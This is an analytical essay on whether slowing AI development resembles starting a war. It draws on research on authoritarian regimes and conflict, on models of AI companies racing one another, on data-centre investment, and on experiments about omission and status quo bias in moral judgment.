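# Slowing AI as the deliberate act: how the choice differs from starting a war

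## What research on starting wars found about unconstrained leaders

Immanuel Kant argued that democracies are more peaceful than dictatorships, and since the end of the Cold War political scientists have tested versions of that claim on large historical datasets. One common explanation is that the people who would suffer from a failed war can remove the leader who wants it. This kind of accountability also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and officials want to slow AI development so that safety work can keep up, and a government's ability to do so depends partly on who at home can block or punish its decisions.

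Starting a war and slowing AI are both deliberate acts, but starting a war creates a danger that would not otherwise arise, while slowing AI is meant to reduce one by delaying, limiting or stopping development already under way. Whether findings about wars also apply to AI depends on why those findings hold.

### Four kinds of dictatorship

For a long time, researchers who studied war lumped all non-democracies together, from Tsarist Russia to communist China. The political scientist Jessica Weeks divided them up, first in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012) and then in a 2014 book, *Dictators at War and Peace*. She first asked whether the leader faces a domestic audience, meaning people at home with the power to punish him or her. In a democracy these are voters, and in a dictatorship they are more often party elites or officers. She also asked whether the audience dislikes force, which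 she judged by whether its members are civilians or soldiers. Officers, she argues, expect less of diplomacy than civilians do, and armed forces can benefit from arms build-ups and war.

The two questions give four types. Alex Weisiger counted how common each type is in Weeks's data for a discussion of the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016). His counts are in country-years, each of which is one country observed for one year, and cover 1945 to 2000.

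| Type | Who can remove the leader? | Cases Weeks places here | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian elites | Soviet Union under Khrushchev, North Vietnam | 627 |
| Junta | Military officers | Argentina in the early 1980s, Japan by 1937 | 294 |
| Boss (civilian leader) | Nobody | Iraq under Saddam Hussein, Soviet Union under Stalin | 548 |
| Strongman (military leader) | Nobody | Egypt under Nasser | 584 |

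Bosses and strongmen both run personalist regimes, which are dictatorships in which one leader controls appointments, security forces and policy, and no institution can remove him.

Weeks tested the theory on militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. Each row of her data records whether one country started a dispute with another in a given year, so Iraq's conduct toward Kuwait in 1990 and Kuwait's conduct toward Iraq that year are separate rows. Working with pairs let her control for things that predict conflict regardless of regime, such as the distance between the two countries. She took the regime types from data that Barbara Geddes, a specialist in authoritarian politics, had collected.

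Weeks found that bosses and strongmen started disputes significantly more often than machines and democracies did. Juntas also started more disputes than machines and democracies. Surprisingly, she found no difference between machines and democracies. On this measure, a dictator who answers to a politburo behaved about as cautiously as a president who answers to voters. Personalist regimes also lost a larger share of their wars, yet their leaders were far more likely to stay in office after losing, which is fairly direct evidence that nobody at home could punish them for it.

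*The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler, 2004) summarises earlier work with similar results, in which single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful and personalist regimes more prone to conflict. That earlier work also used Geddes's data, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Seeking nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapons programme, like a war, begins only if somebody decides to begin it. Many earlier studies had compared democracies with dictatorships and concluded that regime type hardly affects which states seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, separated personalist regimes from the rest and found that they were substantially more likely to seek them.

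They give two reasons why personalist leaders are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Such a leader has an unusually strong motive, because a capable army might overthrow him, whereas a bomb deters foreign intervention and is controlled by scientists. He also meets less resistance, since few people around him can refuse to fund the program or object to the sanctions that follow.

The size of the gap between personalist and other regimes depends on how it is measured. In a draft of *Making it Personal* covering 1946 to 2009, Way and Weeks (2012) used two rival lists of nuclear programme dates. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 per cent of their years, compared with 2.7 per cent for all other regimes. On the other, the figures were 7 and 2.1 per cent. After Way and Weeks controlled for land borders, material capabilities and income per head, and excluded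 economies too small to be plausible candidates, personalist regimes had about five or six times the odds of pursuing a weapon in a given year.

Way and Weeks left a country's record of past disputes out of their main models because personalist rule itself produces disputes, and controlling for a consequence of personalist rule would distort the estimate of its effect. The result held when they added measures of rivalry and conflict as a check.

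Those odds, however, combine starting a nuclear weapons programme with continuing one. Libya sought a bomb from 1970 to 2003 and never built one, so its single decision to start contributes more than thirty years of pursuit. Way and Weeks also estimated the chance that a country without a programme would start one in a given year, which was about 2.5 times as high for personalist regimes as for others. This estimate is better suited to a question about initiation, but it is less certain because it rests on only 15 or 17 programme starts and, in some versions of the model, misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

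Research has found that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to obtain them. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) draws on this research and on the histories of Iraq and Libya. A lack of constraint seems to help leaders start a project more than it helps them finish it.

### What critics dispute

Hein Goemans, one of the reviewers in the discussion by Reiter and colleagues, objected that Weeks studies only one side of a dispute. One state can start a dispute alone, but a war requires both sides to fight. In the standard bargaining model, both sides lose something by fighting, so there is normally a settlement they would both prefer, and a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach it. Weeks replied that her argument fits inside that model. A leader who will not suffer from defeat, who gains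 privately from war or who misjudges the odds has less reason to settle, which shrinks the range of deals acceptable to both sides. This is a fair answer, although it leaves the opponent's moves for others to study.

Goemans also argued that an audience can push a leader into war. A leader who expects his own side to overthrow him may gamble on winning a war, because defeat could hardly leave him worse off. His example was General Galtieri, who led Argentina's junta when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Goemans thought Galtieri feared removal by the navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, who wanted the islands taken. The fear was plausible, because roughly 38 per cent of the 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982 did so irregularly, and about three quarters of those were then exiled, imprisoned or otherwise severely punished. Weeks answered that the junta's members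 had favoured the invasion before they came to power, and that the deposed leaders of comparable juntas usually escaped harsh treatment.

The two accounts differ on Galtieri's motive, but in both, the men who could remove him were pressing for war. An audience restrains a leader only from doing things it dislikes, so Weeks needed her second question as well as her first.

Alexander Downes found a similar problem in the classification. Imperial Japan often had civilian prime ministers, but under the 1889 constitution the army or navy could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister or refusing to name one. The officers who held this blocking power wanted expansion. Weeks replied that she classifies a regime by its audience, not its leader, so Japan in 1937 counts as a junta regardless of who was prime minister. She conceded that Egypt is hard to classify. She codes Nasser as an unconstrained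 strongman, but Downes points to evidence that Nasser's military chief sent troops into Sinai in 1967 without consulting him.

Weisiger doubts that the four regime types cover enough of the non-democratic record. They describe only about two fifths of it, since new or unstable regimes account for 1,475 country-years and other stable autocracies, mostly monarchies, for another 1,446. The evidence on juntas is especially thin. They fought eight wars, four of them Japan's, and a different but reasonable coding of those four would make juntas look as unsuccessful as personalist regimes. Weisiger also noticed that communist states supply over 60 per cent of the country-years for machine regimes, so ideology may have made those regimes cautious. His preliminary check suggested otherwise, because non-communist machine regimes accounted for most of the result.

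A later test split the theory in half. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, argued that a threatened border both strengthens the army in domestic politics and makes conflict likelier. Once he controlled for territorial rivalries, the link between military rule and starting disputes disappeared. Civilian personalist regimes remained the most belligerent of all, and this held across different measures of regime type and conflict. So the claim that soldiers in power are more warlike looks weak, while the claim about leaders whom nobody can remove has stood up better. (Kim found monarchies the most peaceful type, which is awkward for anyone who thinks of kings as unconstrained, though Weisiger notes that a ruling family can be an audience too.)

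Personalist dictators may fight more because of how they come to power, not because they lack constraints. Revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power, and countries that have recently had a revolution fight more. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, compared revolutions with one another and found that those ending in personalist rule were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those ending in other forms of government. Regime type therefore matters even among revolutionary states. But they attribute the difference to both the leader's taste for risk and the absence of anyone to stop him, and Way and Weeks explain their findings on nuclear weapons the same way. None of these estimates shows what would happen if the constraints on an ordinary, cautious leader were removed.

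### The chain of causes and its hidden premise

With those reservations, the explanation runs in four steps.

1. A leader wants a departure from the status quo, such as a neighbour's territory or a nuclear weapon.
2. Other people would bear much of the cost. North Korea's government spent heavily on its nuclear programme in the 1990s while large numbers of North Koreans starved.
3. If those people have power, they can refuse permission beforehand or remove the leader afterwards.
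4. The leader anticipates this and drops the ventures he is not confident about, so fewer departures happen.

Weeks mainly emphasizes the threat of removing leaders after a bad outcome, which works by making them fear failure. Refusing permission, by contrast, stops a venture before anyone knows how it would have turned out, and it stops good ventures along with bad ones.

The fourth step produces peace only if the dangerous option is the one that needs a decision. This is nearly always true of war, and the premise is easy to overlook. If a cabinet cannot agree on an invasion, the troops stay in their barracks. Delay, deadlock and fear of blame all favour safety, so each additional person who can veto a war makes it a little less likely, provided that person dislikes war.

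A war can begin without a decision by the government, as Japan's invasion of Manchuria did in 1931. Officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force stationed there, provoked the war against the prime minister's orders. He announced a policy of "non-aggravation", but field commanders repeatedly ignored instructions from Tokyo. The war would now continue unless the civilian government acted to stop it. The cabinet's weakness might have prevented an invasion that needed its approval, but here it allowed the invasion to continue.

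Dan Reiter, introducing the discussion of Weeks's book, took from her results the reassuring lesson that the United States need not democratise the whole world to have a peaceful one, because a machine such as China after 1976, where elites can hold the leader to account, should be about as cautious as a democracy. The same reasoning may not show that democracies and machines will develop AI carefully and personalist regimes recklessly, because it assumes that the dangerous option is the one that requires a decision. Companies are already building frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and they do not need a new vote of the legislature for each one. The default, meaning what happens if nobody with the authority to decide does so, may be that development continues. In that case restraint is the departure from the status quo, and the people who can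 block a departure can block restraint.

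## In what sense AI development is the default

The claim that AI development is the default can be legal, economic or psychological. The legal claim is that development continues unless an authority decides otherwise. The economic claim is that incentives keep competing companies developing AI, and the psychological claim is that people see continued progress as normal. The argument about blocking power depends only on the legal claim, but the other two affect how hard it would be to slow development.

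### What happens if no authority decides

An American company can train a more capable model without a government licence. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop. Development continues if Congress, the president and the regulators all do nothing.

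The law treats some inputs to AI development differently. A new data centre normally needs building permits and a grid connection, so it doesn't get built if the local authorities never answer. The power to block a data centre therefore works much like the power to block a war, and licensing rules could do the same for models.

### Why one company's abstention does not stop the race

Companies are legally free to develop AI, but that does not explain why they do so, especially when some of their own leaders warn of catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers an explanation by modeling companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

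1. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival.
2. The first company to arrive wins a large prize. A catastrophe, however, harms every company, including any that stayed out of the race.
3. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk rises.
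4. Above a critical number of companies, AGI has a negative expected value even for the company that builds it. They race anyway.

The last step can be rational, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose four companies are racing, AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, and a catastrophe is worth −300 to every company. With a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, AGI is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20 to the winner, so even the winner would prefer that nobody built it. If one company drops out and the others carry on, it expects to lose 90. If it stays in, with a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects 0.25 × 70 − 90 = −72.5, which is better than dropping out.

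*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for two rivals, who race however large the catastrophe would be. This assumes that one rival's withdrawal would barely change the risk. In the example above, if the company's withdrawal cut the risk from 30 to 24 per cent, it would expect to lose only 72 by leaving, which would be slightly better than staying. So the argument for staying is strongest for a company that has little effect on the total risk, and weaker for a leader whose progress the others follow.

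### When rivals respond to a slower company

A company can also stay in the race and commit to going slower. According to a summary of the model by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, which can leave every company better off. Companies spend on speed partly to keep up with others, so when one slows down, its rivals have more room for safety work. The commitment has to be credible because a company that slowed in response to a false promise would fall behind.

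How much rivals slow down matters a lot. Gan tested this in a separate model of three companies, which covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. When the companies race, each uses half its computing power to make models more capable, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The table compares the effect of one company cutting that share with the effect of a common rule that makes all three cut it.

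| Research share after the cut | Rivals' share if only one company cuts | Chance of catastrophe if one cuts | Chance of catastrophe if all cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A share of 0.06 per cent would maximise the companies' joint payoff and stretch the period to 69 months. If only one company adopts it, that company gives up nearly all its research but achieves only 27 per cent of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Rivals may not respond to a small cut, or they may speed up. With three companies, rivals slow down in response to a small cut only if the prize for winning is more than three times the value that each company keeps whether or not it wins, and they speed up if the prize is smaller than that.

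A racing company is reluctant to slow down because it bears the full cost of its own delay and counts only part of the danger that it avoids. In Gan's model, it accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Under a common rule the threshold is only r, because a delay for everyone leaves the odds unchanged. With Gan's values (N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the thresholds are about 0.083 and 0.0025. A racing company therefore demands about 33 times as much safety for each month it gives up.

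These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how strongly real companies compete. Gan took the 75 per cent from a published scenario and chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, a racing company's threshold is about 7 times the common rule's.

AI companies could also stop racing. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model of two companies to examine why this willingness might not be enough. When the risk is low relative to the profits, each company keeps going regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if the other stops, but not otherwise. If a company learns too slowly that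 its rival has stopped, both may race forever, even though both would prefer to stop together.

Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets companies pause and later resume. In it, racing is stable at low risk, both racing and pacing at intermediate risk, and only pacing at high risk. (Pacing, a term from 2026, means slowing capability gains without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Leaders of several companies endorsed it that year.) Pacing becomes harder in the model when companies can hide how capable their unreleased models are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that racing is against a country's or company's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

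So the economic default depends on how dangerous the companies believe AI is and how well they can observe one another. It also differs from a legal default, which applies when nobody chooses anything, because each company chooses to continue based on what it expects the others to choose.

### What companies have already committed to spend

Companies' current spending shows how much they have already decided about the next few years. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. In January their combined forecasts for the whole year were about $640 billion or more. By October they had risen to $720–740 billion.

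Contracts for future years are larger still. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, including $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. Meta accounts for over $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, with payments lasting up to 30 years. The totals include some spending unrelated to data centres, such as content licences and consumer hardware.

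Once a company signs a lease for computing power, continuing AI development becomes more of a default, because the company has to pay unless it negotiates a way out. But the lease doesn't require it to train a more capable model, and the same chips can run existing models for customers. The lease therefore makes a slowdown expensive mainly when the company needs better models to earn back the money.

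### Today's AI or continued growth

People could regard either today's AI or its steady improvement as the status quo. In the first case, each more capable model is a departure, and a company that trains one resembles a government that starts a war. In the second, slowing down is the departure. The difference matters because of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting.

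There is some evidence that people close to AI have treated the current trend as the default. Many people who worried about extinction from AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down when *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) made the case for considering it. Grace suggested that arguing for slower AI feels like obstructing someone else's project, and so seems to carry a higher burden of proof than working on one's own. This treats continuing the project as normal and expects anyone who objects to justify interrupting it.

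Grace also argued that the trend is less inevitable than it looks. People have slowed many valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. Recombinant DNA researchers organised a moratorium on their own experiments. Even without opposition, progress can stall for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

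These cases show that people can slow a valuable technology, but some of them had a legal default that AI lacks. One of Grace's examples is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. Drug developers already needed the agency's permission, so the agency needed no new power to stop them.

The public may expect AI progress to continue without approving of it. In a February 2026 Pew survey cited in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. This suggests that people don't favour continued growth just because it is the current course. But the survey doesn't show which status quo they have in mind, because someone can think progress is too fast and still see a law against it as the unusual step.

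Today's AI carries risks even if we treat it as the status quo. Gan separates the danger of using a model of a given capability from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. A pause removes the second danger but leaves the first, which falls only as safety research catches up. By contrast, a cabinet that decides against an invasion avoids all of the invasion's risks.

### Deliberate progress and accidental war

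AI development requires people to act. Executives approve budgets, order chips and start training runs, and governments help them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, called for faster data-centre permits and for building on federal land. Investors also supply money. According to IT之家, Alphabet and Meta have both begun to spend more cash than their businesses generate, so they have to draw on savings or raise money elsewhere.

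Wars do not always begin with a clear break from peace, as Japan's invasion of Manchuria showed. In July 1914 Russia mobilized in support of Serbia, while Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before the Russian army was ready. Governments still had to declare war, but once Russia had mobilized, German leaders saw waiting as dangerous, and keeping the peace required someone to interrupt a process already under way.

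The difference between war and AI is therefore one of degree, but it still holds because the decisions that advance AI are spread across many organisations. If one AI company cannot agree to train its next model, its competitors can still train theirs, whereas there is usually no other body that can launch a war its cabinet cannot agree on. A government that wants AI development to slow cannot rely on disagreement within a single company.

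### How waiting makes restraint harder

A government that delays a decision about war can often make much the same decision later, but delaying a decision about AI may change what the government can do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development even if they later agreed that they should.

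Barnett starts from one possible system of restraint. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that undermined the limit. They would also check one another's compliance. The paper identifies 15 developments that could make this difficult and classifies only four as reversible.

Barnett considers growing dependence on AI difficult to reverse. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the immediate harm from restraint becomes larger and more visible. Investors also fund data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Voters who rely on AI and companies that are counting on its progress have more to lose from a slowdown, although job losses or misuse could lead the public to favour one.

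Restraint threatens dependence on the trend in AI progress far more than dependence on the current state of AI. Barnett's system would allow people to keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. A hospital that depends on today's AI could therefore carry on much as before, but a company whose loans assume much better models in three years could not. The contracts described above are increasing dependence on the trend.

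Other developments could remove the option. Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 after three years, if training time stayed the same. A limit on large training runs would then have to cover much smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, it may have no way to prove to other governments that it has deleted every copy.

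Barnett expects no clear warning before a point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can tell what a model will be able to do before it is built. The paper therefore recommends early steps, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, that would keep restraint possible without imposing it yet. This argument is strongest for technical changes such as algorithmic progress, which nobody can undo, and weaker for politics, where support for restraint could grow as the risks become more obvious. Restraint is also still possible because chip production remains highly concentrated. But even the early steps need a government to act, and the people who can block a full slowdown can often block those too.

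### Governments and companies

The reversal holds strongly for a government considering limits on private AI companies. If it does nothing, development continues and restraint may become harder. A legislator who blocks a bill to slow AI lets development continue, even if they object only to the bill's wording. This changes when the government is the developer, because a public AI project needs money and staff. Refusing to fund it stops that project, just as refusing to authorise an invasion prevents a war.

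The contrast with starting a war is weak for a company choosing its next training run. Somebody has to assign the chips, engineers and money, and if the directors cannot agree, the run does not start. By blocking it, they can prevent a new risk, just as people with the power to block a war can in the research on war. Competition and long leases make it harder to refuse, but the company still makes the decision.

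## How people judge harm from acting and harm from not acting

People may blame a government more for slowing AI than for doing nothing, even when equal numbers of people die, because it has to act to limit private AI companies. This would be an example of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting (commission) more harshly than equal harm allowed by not acting (omission). Psychologists have measured how differently people treat the two, mostly with short invented stories about sport, medicine and money. None of the experiments below was about AI, so applying them to AI is an inference.

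### Equal harm, unequal blame

In one story John, a club tennis player, is about to play a star in a final. He knows that the star is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In one ending John recommends the dressing. In another the star orders it himself and John keeps quiet. In both endings the star gets a stomach ache and John wins.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students how immoral John was in each ending. Sixty-five per cent rated his silence as less bad than his recommendation, and only one student rated it worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or says nothing while they blame the wrong driver. Sixty-eight per cent rated silence as less bad than lying, and nobody rated it worse. Among the students who rated the two choices differently, the average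 gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale.

Even if John seems more malicious when he speaks up, that does not explain all of the bias. To test this, the researchers wrote an ending in which John is about to recommend the dressing when the star orders it anyway. Of the 33 people who said John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse. Most people in this version, though, showed no bias.

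Many participants said John's silence had not caused the stomach ache. A later story, about a soldier who wants to miss a radio message, tested one source of this belief. In one ending, he points the antenna the wrong way. In another, the antenna works only while he stands beside it, and he steps away. He acts in both, but in the second he would also have missed the message if he had never been there. About half of the 27 participants judged stepping away less bad.

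*Omission bias*, a replication with 313 people, again found that participants rated harm from acting as more immoral than harm from not acting. In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 21 samples and found an average gap of 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Some of their tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. The gap was larger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions.

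### Choosing between two risks

Governments rarely choose between equal harms. Vaccination is more like slowing AI, because in both cases an action meant to reduce one danger can itself cause deaths. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, described a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could have fatal side effects. They asked 20 people for the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child, or support a law requiring vaccination.

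Any vaccine death rate below 10 saves lives, yet the average answer was about 5.5 for their own child and 5.8 for the law. On average, people treated one death from the vaccine as about as bad as 1.7 or 1.8 deaths from flu. The table gives the answers for the law in several versions of the problem, and its last column divides 10 by each answer to approximate the weight people gave to a death after vaccination.

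| Version | Highest death rate accepted (per 10,000) | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine can have fatal side effects | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Side effects kill only a susceptible group, which nobody can identify | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| The same, with a body chemical given as the cause | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Vaccine can kill by giving the child flu | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Vaccine is harmless but sometimes fails | 6.8 | 1.5 |

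People became more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that some unidentified children were susceptible to harm from the vaccine, even though the overall risk was unchanged. Learning that some unidentified children were susceptible to the flu had no significant effect on their reluctance. If people think about AI in the same way, doubts about who would lose from a slowdown will weigh more than equal doubts about who would suffer from continued development.

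Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether studies of this kind show either an omission or a bias. The averages also don't show how many people have no bias. Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to compare a treatment with a 15 per cent risk of brain damage and an infection with a 20 per cent risk. People favoured inaction, the more dangerous option, in only 13 per cent of the comparisons. When the researchers swapped the risks, people favoured the more dangerous treatment in 2 per cent. A minority of 13 per cent could decide a close vote, but it wouldn't stop a measure with broad support.

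### Doing nothing or keeping things as they are

Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the current option, could also make a slowdown harder. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave decision problems to 486 students. Some read that they had inherited money and had to choose among several investments. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of those investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Across the problems, an option that half the students would choose from a neutral list was chosen by about 59 per cent when it was the status quo and 41 per cent when another option was the status quo.

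Earlier decisions influenced policy choices too. Students playing a water commissioner had to divide a limited supply between a town and its farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the original problems with more than 600 people and found strong support for the bias in three.

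Keeping an investment usually means doing nothing, so status quo bias and omission bias are easy to confuse. In *Status-quo and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1992) separated them with stories in which a change happens unless somebody objects. Frank's investment manager asks whether he would mind switching to another company's shares. Frank does not object, and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had kept the old ones. Henry gets a similar request, objects and keeps his shares, and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had switched. Across five stories of this kind, 14 of 20 participants usually thought that the person who acted to prevent the change would feel worse, and 4 usually thought the opposite.

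A second experiment, with 50 people, varied which option was the status quo and which one required action. When people changed their choice because a different option now required action, they moved toward inaction 72 per cent of the time. When they changed it because a different option was now the status quo, they moved toward the status quo only 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

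People who see a much more capable model as a departure from the status quo may still let it arrive, because stopping it requires action. Changing the rules so that progress requires approval may therefore do more to slow AI than persuading people that rapid progress is abnormal.

### When inaction looks worse

People do not always favour inaction. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002), Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues described two football coaches whose teams both lose a match. One has just brought in three new players, and the other has kept the same team. When participants knew nothing about the previous match, 22 per cent thought the coach who had changed nothing would feel more regret. When participants were told that both teams had also lost the previous match, 69 per cent did. Participants also held the passive coach more responsible after an earlier loss.

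The earlier loss mattered only if it suggested a problem with the team. In another version, two amateur teams lost to professionals before losing to other amateurs, and participants split almost evenly over which coach would feel more regret. Losing to professionals had given neither coach much reason to change the team. A serious AI accident could similarly make slowing down seem like the normal response if people see it as evidence of a wider problem. If they blame one careless company, they may still prefer to leave the others alone.

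In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the victim. Participants judged acts more harshly than omissions overall, but the gap was smaller when the person's role carried more responsibility. In *Do no harm*, Baron (1996) gives the example of somebody selling a car who fails to mention a possible fault. People thought this was worse when the buyer was a friend than when the buyer was a stranger, but they thought an outright lie was almost equally bad in either case.

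Voters may blame a minister more than a private citizen for failing to prevent a disaster. But people who imagine themselves in office can still prefer to do nothing. In the brain-damage experiment by Spranca and colleagues, participants playing a public health official rated inaction 23 points above action on a 200-point scale, after the researchers had balanced the risks. The gap was 11 points for those playing a physician and 14 for those playing a patient, though these differences were not statistically significant.

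*The omission strategy* connects the two kinds of judgment by proposing that people choose omissions because they expect others to judge omissions more leniently. If so, an official who expects voters to punish inaction has a reason to act.

### Who acts and who lets it happen

The same deaths can follow from one organisation's act and another's omission.

| Decision | Act or omission | Possible harm |
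|---|---|---|
| A company trains a dangerous model | Act | Deaths caused by the model |
| A government lets the company train it | Omission | The same deaths |
| A government slows AI development | Act | Deaths from diseases that AI would have helped to cure sooner |
| A company chooses not to work on a cure | Omission | The same deaths |

Omission bias protects a government that does nothing from blame, but not a company that builds a dangerous model. Ritov and Baron note that American law similarly holds manufacturers liable for damage from products they make, but not for deciding against making a product, such as a new vaccine. A government loses some of this protection when it helps development along, for example by speeding up permits for data centres.

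A company in a race can partly excuse itself by arguing that its rivals would have built the same model anyway, and the antenna experiment suggests that many people would judge it less harshly for that reason. Spranca and colleagues consider this a poor excuse for the soldier, because he was there and could have let the message through. The excuse is better for a minor company than for a leader, as with the decision to stay in the race.

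Slowing AI is difficult for governments because it changes who gets hurt. Ritov and Baron describe an old dispute over whether to seed hurricanes, which means treating the clouds to weaken the storm. Some people defended leaving a hurricane alone even if seeding would reduce the total damage, because seeding would shift the damage to different people and the government would be responsible to them. Slowing AI could likewise protect people from a future AI disaster while harming patients waiting for a cure.

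People sometimes reject a policy for this reason even when they believe it would do more good than harm. In a study Baron reports, 39 per cent of participants said they would vote for a 100 per cent tax on gasoline to limit global warming. Of those who would not, 48 per cent thought the tax would do more good than harm overall. Most of this group objected that it was unfair (85 per cent) or that it would harm some people (75 per cent).

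A government could earn extra credit for acting if things went well. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov found in experiments with known outcomes that people always judged an act worse than an omission when it led to the worse of two results. The gap shrank or reversed when the act led to the better result. With AI, however, nobody would see the disaster a successful slowdown had prevented, so voters might not know they had got the better result.

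### How the description can change the decision

Suppose slowing AI would cause 1,000 deaths by delaying cures, while continuing has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that kills 200,000 people. Continuing would then cause 2,000 deaths on average, so a government that counts every death equally should slow down.

Now suppose that people give deaths by commission three times the weight of deaths by omission.

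- If slowing is the act, its 1,000 deaths count as 3,000. This outweighs the 2,000 expected deaths from continuing, so development continues.
- If developing is the act, its 2,000 expected deaths count as 6,000. This outweighs the 1,000 deaths from slowing, so development slows.

The two cases have the same number of deaths and differ only in description. One person could apply both descriptions, condemning the company for developing the model and the government for trying to stop it.

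More generally, let C be the deaths from slowing, R the expected deaths from continuing, and w how many times more a death from acting counts than a death from not acting. If slowing is the act, people support it only when R > wC. If developing is the act, they support slowing when R > C/w. With C = 1,000 and w = 3, the thresholds are 3,000 and about 333 expected deaths, or a 1.5 per cent and a 0.17 per cent chance of the disaster. Which option is described as the act affects support for slowing only when R is between these thresholds.

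A weight of three is higher than most of the weights in the vaccination experiment. People gave side effects a weight of 1.7 in the basic version of the law. At that weight, the 1,000 deaths from slowing would count as only 1,700, and people would support a slowdown under either description. Omission bias of that size can block a slowdown only when the slowdown would prevent less than about twice the harm it causes. Someone who thinks the risk is hundreds of times larger than the harm from delay must have another reason to oppose a slowdown, such as doubting that it would work.

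### Whether a delayed cure is a harm

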